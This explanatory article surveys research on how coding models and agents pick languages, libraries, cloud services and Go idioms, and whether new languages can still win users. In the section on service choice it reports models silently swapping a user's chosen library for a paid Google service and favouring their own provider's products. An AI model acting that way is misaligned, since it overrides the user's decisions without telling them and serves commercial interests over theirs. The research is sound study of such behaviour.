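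Prompting could close much of that gap. The researchers tried three prompts on two models, asking them to rank the languages first (as in the trading-platform example), to reason step by step about the language, or to double-check their choice. Across the three prompts, the top-ranked language was the most used in 23 of 30 combinations. The models could evidently make a better-reasoned choice but did not when they went straight to writing code. Many later models reason at length before they write, which may have a similar effect without a special prompt.

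### What coding agents picked in 2026

A coding agent is a model that edits files, runs commands and tests, and corrects its own work in a loop. When a programmer asks an agent to add a database, the agent can install one and write the code that uses it, so the agent's default choice may go into the product without anyone comparing the options.

*What Claude Code Actually Chooses* (Ong and Vikati, 2026) tested Anthropic's agent on 2,430 requests that named no tool, such as "add user authentication" and "i need a database, what should i use". The agent worked in four small starter projects: a web application built with Next.js, a Python service built with FastAPI, a browser application built with React, and a command-line tool. The requests covered 20 kinds of tool in five phrasings each. Three models ran each request three times, and the researchers reset the project after every run. They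 could identify a main choice in 2,073 answers.

| Job | Most picked | Some established rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic builds and tests | GitHub Actions, 152 of 162 | GitLab CI, CircleCI and Jenkins, 0 |
| Payments | Stripe, 64 of 70 | PayPal, 0 |
| Tracking the state of a web page | Zustand, 57 of 88 | Redux, 0 |
| Sending email | Resend, 64 of 102 | SendGrid, 7 |
| Testing (all languages) | Vitest, 101 of 171 | Jest, 7 |

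A preference for the familiar would explain the choice of GitHub Actions and Stripe, but not the choices in the last three rows. Redux and Jest are older and better known than Zustand and Vitest. The agent clearly had information about both, since it mentioned Redux 23 times without ever making it the main choice and offered Jest as a second choice 31 times.

Express, a long-established JavaScript web server framework, was also never picked, but that result means much less. The Next.js project already had its own way of handling web requests, the Python project used FastAPI, and the React project had no server. Adding Express to any of them would usually have meant ignoring the existing code. Ong and Vikati acknowledge that the starter projects constrained the agent's choice in several categories.

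The results call for caution for other reasons too. Ong and Vikati work for Amplifying, a company that sells private versions of these tests to tool vendors, so it gains if vendors believe agents decide which products succeed. Claude Code itself sorted the answers into categories. Each combination of model, project and kind of tool had at most 15 answers. Rewording a request changed the top tool about a quarter of the time, and three identical runs all produced the same choice in 73 per cent of cases.

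Within those limits, the three models made different choices. In the Next.js project, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose Prisma, a database tool from 2019, in 79 per cent of its picks, and Drizzle, from 2022, in the rest. Claude Opus 4.5 chose Drizzle in 60 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 in all of them. For background jobs in the Python project, Sonnet 4.5 always chose Celery, while Opus 4.6 never did and most often used a feature built into FastAPI. The newer models did not always pick the newer tool, but these changes count against the idea that a model simply chooses the oldest one.

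### Writing the code instead of importing it

In February, the agent's most common single choice was to write the feature itself rather than use a tool, which it did in 252 of 2,073 picks. Ong and Vikati checked 50 of these by hand and judged about 80 per cent to be real cases of building from scratch, so the true number is probably somewhat lower.

Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* repeated the requests with two newer Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, which chose custom code more often. The table gives the share of picks that were custom code, overall and for caching (keeping results ready for reuse), monitoring (recording errors and performance) and feature flags (switching parts of a program on and off).

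| Model | Newest training data | All picks | Caching | Monitoring | Feature flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | August 2025 | 11% | 0% | 12% | 66% |
| Opus 4.5 | August 2025 | 11.8% | 27% | 24% | 64% |
| Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | 13.7% | 33% | 32% | 78% |
| Opus 4.8 | January 2026 | 20.5% | 46% | 35% | 75% |
| Fable 5 | January 2026 | 21.4% | 57% | 42% | 71% |

When asked to "add caching" in the Python project, Sonnet 4.5 proposed Redis, a widely used program for storing temporary data. Fable 5 instead wrote a small cache that kept values in memory for 30 seconds, explaining that the project ran as a single process and had no Redis server. All 16 times Fable 5 wrote its own cache, it named Redis as the eventual replacement.

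The setting made such answers more likely. In another case, Fable 5 built its own login system because Supabase, the outside service, required an account and keys that only the user could create. A starter project with no users also has little need for heavy infrastructure. But the older models worked under the same conditions, so the setting cannot explain why the share of custom code nearly doubled.

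Custom code reduces a program's dependence on popular libraries, but it is not necessarily new. For example, a cache whose entries expire after a fixed time is a standard pattern. The later agents imported fewer familiar products but may still have written familiar code in their place.

Large, established services held their position. Fable 5 chose GitHub Actions in all 55 relevant answers and Stripe in all 21. Amplifying argues that agents still choose these services because they cannot rebuild them in an afternoon, whereas a feature flag needs little more than a settings file. This explanation is reasonable, but shadcn/ui, a collection of ready-made interface parts that Amplifying also calls hard to rebuild, fell from 90 to 52 per cent of picks.

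### Agents in existing projects

*A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) looked at established projects, where developers have already made many of the choices that a starter project leaves open. It covers 26,760 pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can accept or reject. Five coding agents wrote them for 1,832 GitHub projects that used TypeScript or JavaScript, Python, Go or C#.

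The agents imported 3,988 different external libraries, far more than the 32 to 39 in the earlier study. Twist and Zhang suggest that agents choose more broadly because they have the context of a real project and work more independently. But only 1.3 per cent of the pull requests added a new library to the project. Many of the imported libraries must have been there already, so much of the variety probably reflects earlier decisions by each project's developers. The study had no comparable human pull requests, so it is hard to say whether agents broaden or narrow the range.

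When agents did add libraries, their 2,128 additions covered 1,119 different libraries, although a few pull requests that set up whole new projects account for much of the variety. The most common additions were tools for testing and development. Vitest and Drizzle were among the ten external libraries agents imported most often in TypeScript, so working projects, not only Amplifying's starters, were using these newer tools in 2025.

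An agent therefore has the most influence when a project is new. In an established project, it mostly follows the existing code, whether modern or old.

### Whose services do models use?

Some choices send money to a particular company. For *The Invisible Hand*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) asked seven models from 2023 and 2024 to write Python programs in 30 situations that call for an outside service or library, such as speech recognition or cloud hosting. They measured how concentrated the choices of provider were with the Gini index, which is 0 when every provider appears equally often and approaches 1 when one provider accounts for nearly all the choices. The median was 0.80. For speech recognition, more than 78 per cent of the programs used Google's service.

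For cloud hosting, more than 30 per cent of the programs used Amazon, close to its 32 per cent share of the cloud market. Only 2 per cent used Microsoft Azure, which had 23 per cent of the market, so market share cannot fully explain the models' choices. How often each service appears in public code still might, because market share measures what customers spend, and companies keep much of their code private. The prompts also asked for "open-source services", which may have steered the models away from some commercial products. Zhang and colleagues had no access to the training data, so they could not settle the question.

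Models sometimes replaced a service that the user had already chosen. A researcher asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to fix a program built on Dragonfly, a free speech-recognition library, and the model rewrote it to use Google's paid service. Of 571,057 answers to requests that included existing code, 2 per cent contained such a replacement. The rate was highest when the task was to debug a program or translate it into another language. In a small study, 87 per cent of participants did not notice the change.

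Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026) have since tested whether models favour their own developer's products, in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* They compared ten models tied to a cloud or service provider with three controls that had no such tie, from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI. The controls were needed because a Google model might use Google's services often simply because every model does. If a Google model used them in 60 per cent of cases and the controls averaged 45 per cent, the bias would be 15 percentage points.

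When asked directly for code, six of the ten models showed a statistically significant bias towards their own provider, of up to 18.8 points. The largest bias rose to 39.2 points when models worked as agents and wrote a ten-file project. When the first file used the model's own provider, later files also used it up to 90.3 per cent of the time, even though they did unrelated jobs and could have used any provider. The first choice did not necessarily cause the later ones, because a model with a strong preference would pick its own provider each time anyway. Using a single provider can also be good engineering, since it means one account, one bill and one set of rules to learn.

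Amplifying's *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (2026) found similar differences between the two best-known agents. Codex, here OpenAI's agent rather than the 2021 model of the same name, chose Statsig, which OpenAI owns, for feature flags in 27 per cent of 75 answers. Claude Code never chose it. Claude Code chose Bun to run JavaScript in 63 per cent of 30 answers, against 13 per cent for Codex, and Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025. Amplifying calls these gaps correlational. It reports that the training data of the Claude model tested ended in August 2025, before the purchase, so news of the purchase is an unlikely cause. Later tuning could still have contributed, as could the amount and quality of each tool's documentation.

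The two agents chose the same winner in 7 of 12 categories, and in 6 of those the winner was custom code.

### Old idioms in Go

Changing a library can alter how a whole program works, but many improvements in a programming language are much smaller. Donovan (2026), in *Using go fix to modernize Go code*, describes what the Go team saw in December 2024, as programmers were rapidly adopting AI assistants. The assistants tended to write Go in the style of the mass of older code they had learned from, even where the language had gained a better way. Suppose a program needs to keep a number between 0 and 100. Go programmers used to write:

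`x := f()`
`if x < 0 { x = 0 }`
`if x > 100 { x = 100 }`

Since version 1.21, released in 2023, Go has had built-in `min` and `max` functions, and one line is enough:

`x := min(max(f(), 0), 100)`

The frequency of older Go code in the training data easily explains why the assistants default to it. More surprisingly, they often kept to the old style even when told to "always use the latest idioms of Go 1.25". Sometimes, when a programmer named a specific feature, the model responded that it didn't exist.

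*Write Modern Go Code With Junie and Claude Code*, by the programming-tool company JetBrains, distinguishes two reasons a model may write outdated code. The model may have been trained before a newer feature existed, or it may have seen the newer form many times but the older one more often. In JetBrains's example, an agent writes a five-line loop to check whether a list contains a value, although `slices.Contains` had been in Go's standard library since version 1.21. Missing knowledge is a poor explanation for a model such as Claude Opus 4.6, because JetBrains puts its training cut-off at May 2025, nearly two years after that release. However, that model could not have learned the features of Go 1.26 in training, because they were released in February 2026.

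If the model has seen a function in training, a reminder that names it, such as "use `slices.Contains`", may be enough. For a function introduced after the training cut-off, the prompt needs to include an explanation or an example. The instruction "Use the latest idioms" doesn't name a function or show how to use one, and it requires the model to work out which of the idioms it has learned are the latest.

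Zhang and colleagues found a similar difference between general and specific instructions for services rather than idioms. On a set of prompts that included many known to cause trouble, the models replaced the user's chosen service in about 30 per cent of answers. Asking for a fair and objective answer raised the rate to about 44 per cent, while telling the model to use the service already in the code lowered it to 10 per cent.

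Models can stop following even specific instructions during a long task. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), which describes four attempts to have models carry out research on their own, reports that the models kept returning to popular libraries despite explicit instructions. The researchers then supplied documentation and named the libraries to use at the coding stage. This did not fully solve the problem, because when an experiment failed, the model often attributed the failure to the library imports and went back to the versions it had learned in training.

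Versions matter because a call that worked in one release of a library may fail in the next. Agents seem to specify versions more often than models that only answer questions. Twist and Zhang found that agents specified a version for 75 per cent of the libraries they added, whereas in an earlier study of conversations with models, about 9 per cent of the conversations that discussed libraries mentioned versions. The two figures are not directly comparable, since a project's dependency file, unlike a conversation, has a place for the version. The specified version may not be the newest, but specifying it makes the code more likely to run as written, even if the code uses an older method.

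### Tools that supply the newer form

The Go team's main answer is a set of dozens of small programs, called modernisers, that find old patterns in code and replace them with new ones without relying on the model. They run inside code editors and through the command `go fix`, which can update a whole project at once. According to Donovan, the group that approves changes to Go now considers whether each new feature should come with a moderniser. The team also hopes that later models will learn the newer idioms from modernised public code.

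A moderniser follows fixed rules, so it makes the same replacement however rare the new form is. It first checks which version of Go the file requires and leaves the old form alone if the new one would not compile. Coding agents can also receive the modernisers' suggestions while they work.

These rules are harder to write than the short examples suggest, because a program may rely on the behaviour of an idiom that looks outdated. The team built a moderniser that replaced `append([]string{}, slice...)`, an old way to copy a list, with the clearer `slices.Clone(slice)`. It left that moderniser out of `go fix` after finding that the two expressions can give slightly different results when the list is empty, which in rare cases causes a bug.

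JetBrains instead tries to get the agent to write modern code in the first place. Its plugin reads the project's Go version and gives the agent a list of suitable features. The version described in *Help AI Coding Agents Write Up-To-Date Code With Modern Golang Skills* covers Go up to 1.27 and has two commands. `list` returns one-line rules, newest first, and `explain` returns a fuller description with code before and after the change. For a project on Go 1.25, the plugin leaves out features from 1.26 and later, which the project cannot use.

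This design addresses both causes that JetBrains identified. The short rules counter the model's tendency to favour code that is frequent in its training data, and the worked examples supply what it could not have learned. Neither of the company's posts reports how much the agents' code changed as a result, so the best measurements of a remedy come from the studies of languages and services, where ranking the options first or naming the service to keep made a large difference.

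### Why newer libraries but older idioms?

In 2026 JetBrains complained about old idioms in code written by Claude Code, the same agent that chose other tools over Redux and Jest in Amplifying's tests. Any explanation has to account for why an agent would pick a recent database tool but write a loop in an older style.

Frequency in the training corpus fits the Go idioms and most of what Twist and colleagues found about libraries, but it fits their Python results less well. Python has not historically been the most used language on GitHub, so an even sample of the site should have produced a more balanced mix than 90 to 97 per cent Python. Twist and colleagues suspect that model developers favour Python when they assemble training data or tune the model afterwards.

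The 2024 and 2026 results differ partly because of context. The earlier prompts were a sentence or two with no surrounding code, while the agents worked inside projects built on recent frameworks. Zustand may well be more common than Redux in code that uses a recent version of Next.js, even if Redux is far more common overall. A model that only matched frequencies would then pick Zustand in such a project, for the same reason that it writes the newer Go loop in a file that already contains one.

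Context cannot explain why models chose differently in the same project. Ong and Vikati attributed the move from Prisma to Drizzle to more recent training data. But Amplifying's later report gives the same August 2025 cut-off for all three models involved, so newer data is an unlikely cause. Opus 4.8, with training data up to January 2026, also sometimes went back to Prisma, the older tool. The mix of training data may have changed while its end date stayed the same, or the models may have been tuned differently. Sonnet and Opus models also differ in size.

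The rise in custom code points more strongly to tuning or to greater ability. Redis dates from 2009 and every model in the test could describe it, so the change cannot come from forgetting or from a lack of examples. Reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks could favour self-contained code, because a program that needs no outside account or server has fewer ways to fail a check. This is a conjecture, and testing it would require Anthropic's training details. The habit also seems broader than a preference for any particular product. On 248 shared prompts, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 agreed 95 per cent of the time on whether to write the feature or use a tool, but only 80 per cent of the time on the exact choice.

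Merit must account for some of the choices. A small in-memory cache is a good answer for a program that runs as a single process, and many programmers would pick Vitest over Jest for a new project. Ong and Vikati say that their counts cannot separate a tool's quality from its frequency in the training data. But merit cannot explain every choice, because two leading agents gave different answers, Bun and Node.js, to the same question about the same project, and these cannot both have been the better choice.

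Later training may change models' choice of libraries more than their choice of idioms, because a library affects whether a program installs, runs and passes its tests. Training on those results can move a model away from the most common option. Equivalent idioms all pass the same tests, so models will keep favouring the older one unless raters or carefully chosen examples favour the new form. If this is right, old idioms should persist even as models get better at choosing tools. Checking it would mean giving the same Go files to successive models and counting the idioms they write, as Amplifying did for libraries. Neither Donovan nor JetBrains reports such counts.

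## Can models work in rare languages, and can a new language still win users?

A programmer can override a model's default by naming a language, but that helps only if the model writes the language well. According to the argument for a freeze, models make more mistakes in rare languages because there is little public code to train on. Programmers who rely on models then get less done in those languages, so fewer choose them. They publish little code in them, and the next models again have few examples. A new language is in the worst position because it starts with almost no code.

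Much of this loop existed before AI. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (Gu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2013 study by Meyerovich and Rabkin as finding that libraries, existing code and community size drove the adoption of languages more than technical merit alone. A language with few users had few libraries, which kept new users away. Yet Go and Rust grew quickly under those conditions. The argument that models freeze programming practice holds only if they put new languages at a further disadvantage, large enough to stop languages that would otherwise have spread.

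### One attempt per problem

The "Matthew effect" is a sociologist's term for the rich getting richer. To test for it, Gu and colleagues took 3,011 problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises that checks solutions automatically. Five models from 2024 and 2025 wrote one solution to each problem in each of nine languages, over 135,000 programs in all. The table shows the Pass@1 scores of DeepSeek-V3, which did best, in five of the languages. Pass@1 is the share of problems solved by the first program submitted.

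| Language | GitHub projects with over 100 stars | All problems | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 185,000 | 80% | 89% | 85% | 59% |
| Go | 45,000 | 77% | 88% | 82% | 54% |
| Rust | 38,000 | 71% | 84% | 76% | 47% |
| Erlang | 1,200 | 24% | 49% | 21% | 5% |
| Racket | 450 | 21% | 43% | 18% | 5% |

Accuracy is much lower in the two rare languages than in Python, but it does not fall steadily as the amount of public code shrinks. Rust has about a fifth as many well-known projects as Python, yet accuracy in Rust was within nine points of accuracy in Python. Accuracy was slightly higher in Go than in JavaScript, which has almost four times as many projects. A new language may therefore need only a minimum amount of public code, well below what Python has. The minimum seems to be higher for weaker models, since GPT-4o-mini solved 42 per cent of the problems in Python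 and 24 per cent in Rust.

In tests by Gu and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 solved more problems in Python than in Erlang, by 40 percentage points on easy problems, 64 on medium ones and 55 on hard ones. The ratio between the two solve rates kept growing with difficulty, from about 2 to 1 on easy problems to 13 to 1 on hard ones. Gu and colleagues also state that the gap between popular and niche languages reaches 95 points on hard problems, but this cannot be right, because no model they tested solved more than 59 per cent of the hard problems in any language.

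Most failed programs in Erlang and Racket did not compile, meaning the language's own software rejected them before they could run. Gu and colleagues conclude that the models had not learned the basic rules of these languages. The paper's table appears to swap two columns for DeepSeek-V3. With those columns switched back, 48 per cent of the model's Erlang programs and 60 per cent of its Racket programs failed to compile. Compile errors were also its most common failure in C++, Java, Go and Rust, but they affected only 14 to 21 per cent of programs in those languages.

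The experiment itself may have caused some of these errors. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved none of the 3,011 problems in Erlang, including the 765 easy ones, which looks more like one repeated mistake than a general lack of skill. A quarter of Gemini 2.5 Flash's programs in C++ and Java failed to compile, although both languages have plenty of public code. The script that removed comments and surrounding text from each answer before submission may have damaged some working programs.

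The models also could not read an error message and try again. If each attempt at an Erlang problem had an independent 24 per cent chance of success, five attempts would solve it 75 per cent of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that gets a rule of the language wrong tends to break it again, but an error message often identifies the broken rule.

Gu and colleagues did allow retries when they tested frameworks, the libraries that set a program's overall structure. They asked three coding tools to build 17 everyday applications, such as a library catalogue and a ticket-booking site, with six combinations of frameworks. Two of the tools ran Claude Sonnet 4 and one ran GPT-5. The experimenters wrote no code and only passed error messages back to the tools. With Django, with React and Express, or with Vue and Spring Boot, the tools completed most of the applications,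 often within one to three attempts. With Svelte and FastAPI, or with SolidJS and the Rust framework Actix, many applications took more than five attempts or never worked.

Popularity alone does not explain this, because FastAPI had slightly more GitHub stars than Django. FastAPI is much younger, though, so there may be less code that uses it. In eight other tasks, where a less common technology might have been the better fit, code using mainstream tools needed one or two rounds of correction, while code using niche tools often needed five to ten. The labels for these tasks are unreliable, because the paper describes option A as mainstream in every task, but in the printed prompts for two of them, option A is a Rust or an Elixir framework.

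Gu and colleagues call the extra effort an "AI productivity tax" on niche technology. They acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of AI from the advantages popular languages already had. They also did not measure whether the extra effort makes anyone switch languages, which the freeze argument most depends on.

### A test in which Elixir beats Python

*AutoCodeBench*, by Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025), reports scores that seem to contradict these results. The benchmark has 3,920 problems spread evenly over 20 languages. Claude Opus 4 solved 80 per cent of the problems in Elixir, a language that runs on Erlang's platform, and 69 per cent in Racket, but only 40 per cent in Python. Both studies tested the same version of DeepSeek-V3, which solved 80 per cent of the LeetCode problems in Python and 21 per cent in Racket, but 37 per cent of the AutoCodeBench problems in Python and 59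 per cent in Racket.

The way the researchers selected problems explains much of the reversal. To keep the test difficult, they ran a moderately capable model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, ten times on each problem and discarded any problem it solved every time. This removed a quarter of the Python problems. In rare languages, the filtering model often failed because it was weak in the language, so easy problems stayed in. Chou and colleagues suggest this explanation themselves. Before filtering, the Elixir problems were no harder than the Python ones, since they are translations of Python problems from the same pool.

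The scores of very small models support this explanation. Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B solved 35 per cent of the Elixir problems and 12 per cent of the Python problems, but such a small model is unlikely to know Elixir three times as well as Python. Together, the tested models solved 97.5 per cent of the Elixir problems but only 63 per cent of the Python problems.

The researchers also made a shorter version of the test from problems that relatively few models had solved. On that version, Claude Opus 4 scores 9 points higher in Elixir than in Python, compared with 40 points higher on the full test. Choosing problems by how many models solved them pushes the scores for all languages closer together, so the smaller gap does not prove that the model is about equally good at both.

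AutoCodeBench is therefore poor evidence that models write Elixir better than Python. But it shows that DeepSeek-V3 could write working Racket for more than half of a varied set of problems, so its LeetCode results must understate its ability to follow Racket's basic rules. Three rounds of corrections using error messages also raised DeepSeek-V3's average across the 20 languages from 48 to 60 per cent.

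### Agents with a compiler and tests

Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026), in *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, tested five models as coding agents on the same 100 programming-contest problems in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml. (Tokenmaxxing means running up an AI bill on purpose.) Using the same problems makes the comparison fair, and using agents makes it more realistic than allowing a single attempt. The agents could see all the tests and had up to 40 turns and ten minutes per problem. The Stack v2, a large public collection of code, holds around 200 gigabytes each of Python and Java, 12 of Rust and even less of OCaml.

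The table shows the share of problems for which an agent wrote a fully working program at some point, and how many tokens it produced compared with its work on the same problem in Python.

| Model | Solved in Python | Solved in OCaml | Tokens, Java | Tokens, OCaml |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 97% | 1.30 times | 1.30 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 95% | 1.18 times | 1.28 times |
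| GLM-5.2 | 100% | 99% | 1.34 times | 1.54 times |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 84% | 77% | 1.21 times | 1.69 times |
| Gemma 4 26B | 84% | 62% | no clear difference | 1.44 times |

For the three strongest models, the gap in success between Python and OCaml had almost disappeared, but OCaml still took more tokens. Scarce training data explains only part of this difference. GPT-5.5 needed as many extra tokens in Java as in OCaml, although The Stack v2 holds about as much Java as Python. It seems to need more tokens for any language other than Python. A 30 per cent larger token bill is unlikely to deter a team with a good reason to use OCaml.

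Across the three open models in the table (GLM, Qwen and Gemma), the median OCaml session used 6,706 tokens, compared with 2,548 for Python. Much of the difference came from agents correcting errors. The extra tokens did not come from longer programs, since the median finished OCaml program was 272 tokens long, about the same as in Java.

Gemma's failures show how this happened. Of its failed OCaml versions, 92 per cent did not compile, so it rarely got feedback on whether its method was right. On one problem it kept producing identical copies of its earlier broken programs until it correctly identified the error. The method it had used all along then passed every test.

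The stronger models wrote OCaml successfully, but they often worked out a solution first in Python, the more familiar language. GPT-5.5 ran some Python on 27 per cent of the OCaml problems. On one hard problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 spent 23 turns experimenting in Python, and its first OCaml program then passed all 42 tests.

Deliberately awkward languages are a harsher test. Brainfuck has eight commands, which move along a strip of memory and change the numbers in it. In Befunge-98, the program is a grid, and execution can move through it in any direction. Whitespace ignores everything except spaces, tabs and line breaks, and a Shakespeare program reads like a play. For *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) wrote 80 short problems that the best models solved every time in Python or JavaScript. They gave five models the documentation for each awkward language. Some versions of the test added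 three solved examples or up to five rounds of correction, but no score exceeded 11.2 per cent in any version.

A few months later, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested coding agents on the same problems. The agents could run unlimited local trials, submit up to three answers per problem, and keep their files from one problem to the next. The table compares the results for GPT-5.4, which both studies tested.

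| Language | Tagged projects on GitHub | Best result in the first study | As an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% | 98.8% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 100% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% | 100% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 100% |

The same model went from solving almost no problems to solving almost all of them, although the amount of public code had not changed. The amount of public code is also a poor guide to which of these languages was hardest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved every problem in Whitespace but only 15 per cent in Brainfuck, which has 16 times as many public projects. Brainfuck's design makes long programs fragile, however many examples a model has seen.

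The best agents coped with that fragility by writing Python programs that generated the Brainfuck or Befunge-98 code, a technique called metaprogramming. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 1,884-character Brainfuck program directly, and it failed. The model then wrote a Python generator, which produced a working program of 24,500 characters. In Python the model could name memory locations and reuse working parts, whereas in raw Brainfuck it had to track every position itself. When the researchers banned generators, Opus fell from 64 solved Brainfuck problems to 27, and GPT-5.4 from 79 to 29. JavaScript and Rust worked nearly as well as Python for the generators, so the benefit came from working in a familiar language.

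Written advice alone did not let weaker agents catch up. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed at 12 of 80 Brainfuck problems when given a description of the strategy, but solved 64 when given a small library of working generator code. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved only 7 even with the library. This suggests that the maker of a new language may help a mid-range model more by supplying ready-made tools than by writing another page of guidance. It also suggests that the freeze argument still partly holds for people who use small, cheap models.

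### Learning a language from its documentation

Cangjie, a general-purpose language that Huawei released in June 2024, is a more realistic candidate for adoption than a language like Brainfuck. In *Bridging the Knowledge Void*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) adapted 155 short Python exercises to Cangjie by hand. They compared models given only the task, models that could also search the official documentation, and an agent that could do both that and run code and submit trial answers.

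| Model | Task only | One search | Up to five searches | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45% | 59% | 66% | 82% |
| Qwen3-Max | 8% | 46% | 53% | 74% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3% | 40% | 47% | 63% |

Qwen3-Max's score as an agent fell from 74 to 54 per cent without the tools for running code, and it fell just as far without the tool that searched the documentation by meaning. Ordinary keyword search is less useful for a new language, because a model that doesn't know the language's terms has trouble guessing what to search for.

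A model specially trained on Cangjie scored only 35 per cent. Shen and colleagues see this as a sign that learning during the task works better than training on a small corpus. But the model had just 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), so its small size may explain the low score equally well.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45 per cent of the exercises without any help, even though its training data ended little more than a year after Cangjie's release. It may have learned some Cangjie from public material or guessed well from similar languages. Either way, it need not take many years before models can write some code in a new language.

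Without documentation, though, even strong models can fail completely. *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested models on FORM, a language for manipulating algebraic formulas. On a set of tasks that depended on FORM's own idioms, none of them wrote a valid program, including GLM-5.2, which solved 99 per cent of Wu and colleagues' OCaml problems. GLM-5.2 did complete 41 per cent of a different set of self-contained problems, closer to general symbolic programming, also without documentation. The model could apparently transfer general skills to FORM, but it could not work out its idioms without documentation.

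In *Perhaps not Boring Technology after all*, the developer Simon Willison (2026) writes that he had expected coding agents to push programmers towards well-established technology, because models helped much more with Python and JavaScript than with less common languages. By March 2026 he doubted that this still held. When he began a session by telling an agent to run the help command of one of his brand-new tools, the agent could use the tool well. In projects with private or very recent libraries, agents picked up the patterns from existing code, then tested their work and added what was missing.

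This is one experienced programmer's account, and a new command-line tool is much easier to learn than a new language. Still, the Cangjie results support it. One drawback is that an agent has to read the documentation again in each new session, while its knowledge of Python comes from training and takes up no space in the prompt.

Willison distinguishes what agents can use from what they recommend. He cites Ong and Vikati's finding that Claude Code nearly always chose GitHub Actions and Stripe, but says he is interested in what happens when a person chooses something else. Both matter for a new language. Programmers lose little by choosing it if agents can learn it, but if agents never suggest it, programmers have to hear about it some other way.

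Some toolmakers now publish "skills", packages of instructions that an agent can load when needed. Willison lists Remotion, Supabase, Vercel and Prisma among them. A skill helps an agent use a product after someone has chosen it, but there is little reason to expect an agent to recommend a product just because a skill for it exists.

### Training without a large corpus

Developers can also train a model in a rare language without collecting much code in it. *Agnostics*, by Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025), uses reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The model writes a complete program that reads input and prints an answer, and the reward is 1 if the output is correct for every test and 0 otherwise. Because the reward depends only on the output, the same problems work for any language. Adding a language takes a short file that specifies how to install it and run a program, sometimes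 with brief advice on common mistakes. The researchers added Fortran and OCaml in about an hour each.

For each problem, the model writes 32 programs, and training compares each program's reward with the average of the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training then makes programs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If 2 of the 32 programs work, the average reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is about 0.24. Each working program has an advantage of about 3.9 and each failure about −0.26, so the two successes have a large influence. If all 32 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

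A model therefore needs to succeed occasionally before training, but very few successes are enough. Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, initially solved the Fortran training problems in only 0.09 per cent of attempts, which gave 158 working programs from 32 attempts at each of 5,369 problems. After training, its score on a separate set of contest problems rose from 0 to 15 per cent in Fortran, from 11 to 23 per cent in Lua, from 10 to 22 per cent in Julia, and from 1 to 7 per cent in OCaml.

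Trial and error worked much better than imitation. When the researchers instead trained Qwen 3 4B on nearly 2,000 Fortran programs written by Claude Sonnet 4, a far larger model, it scored only 3 per cent. The version trained by trial and error also beat Sonnet 4 itself, which scored 12 per cent with extended reasoning.

These scores are still low, and the experiments used models of at most 8 billion parameters. But the method weakens an important step in the freeze argument because it replaces a large corpus with a working compiler and a set of problems. A new language has a compiler from the start, and researchers can convert many of the problems from Python.

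However, a model could learn to write Fortran that passes every test but whose style no Fortran programmer would consider good. The makers of a new language also cannot retrain a closed commercial model. They depend on its developer, who has more reason to improve the model's performance in languages that many customers already use.

### What language designers expect

Languages designed for people may still be useful even if agents write most code. Some programmers suggest that models should produce machine code directly, but José Valim (2026), in *Evolving programming languages in the AI era*, and Mark Seemann (2026), in *Which programming language is best suited for LLM-based generation?*, both reject this. Machine code works on only one kind of processor, so a program for several kinds would need a separate version for each. Valim, who created Elixir, adds that languages offer different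 guarantees, and that no single low-level language could provide them all. Erlang and Elixir, for example, divide a program into isolated processes, which helps to contain failures.

Seemann and Valim both want languages to offer more guarantees now that convenience for the writer matters less. Seemann, a programmer and author, favours a strict type system, in which the compiler rejects a program that could, for example, treat a missing value as a number. Such rules may be tiresome for people, but they prevent whole classes of mistakes in code that nobody reads closely. His example is Idris, a little-used language whose type system is even more expressive than Haskell's. Valim makes a similar case for type annotations. People like a compiler that works out types by itself because writing them down is tedious, but the tedium doesn't matter when agents write the code, and explicit types give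 the compiler more to check.

Wu and colleagues' results are a poor test of this view. Their agents used more tokens in OCaml and usually in Rust, which both have strict compilers, than in Python. But every agent had a full set of tests, which would catch many of the same mistakes as a strict compiler. Strict checking should help more in ordinary projects, where tests are incomplete, but contest problems cannot show how much more.

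A language that is better designed for agents will not necessarily win users. Seemann thinks a new language made for models would make the most sense, but he expects JavaScript or Python to become the standard "if things go as they usually go". Meyerovich and Rabkin's findings give reason to expect this gap between the most sensible language and the one that becomes standard.

William Cotton (2026), in *How a New DSL May Survive in the Era of LLMs*, describes a second feedback loop, besides the one through training data. (A DSL, or domain-specific language, is a small language for one kind of job.) Established languages have type checkers, testing tools and editors that catch an agent's mistakes at once. Agents therefore work better in those languages, and people use agents to write still more code in them, which later models learn from. Cotton advises designers of new languages to provide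 the same kind of support, including good documentation, precise error messages, a way to try the language in a web browser, and a file of instructions for agents. He notes that agents can now help to build these tools and expects an explosion of new languages, mostly small ones.

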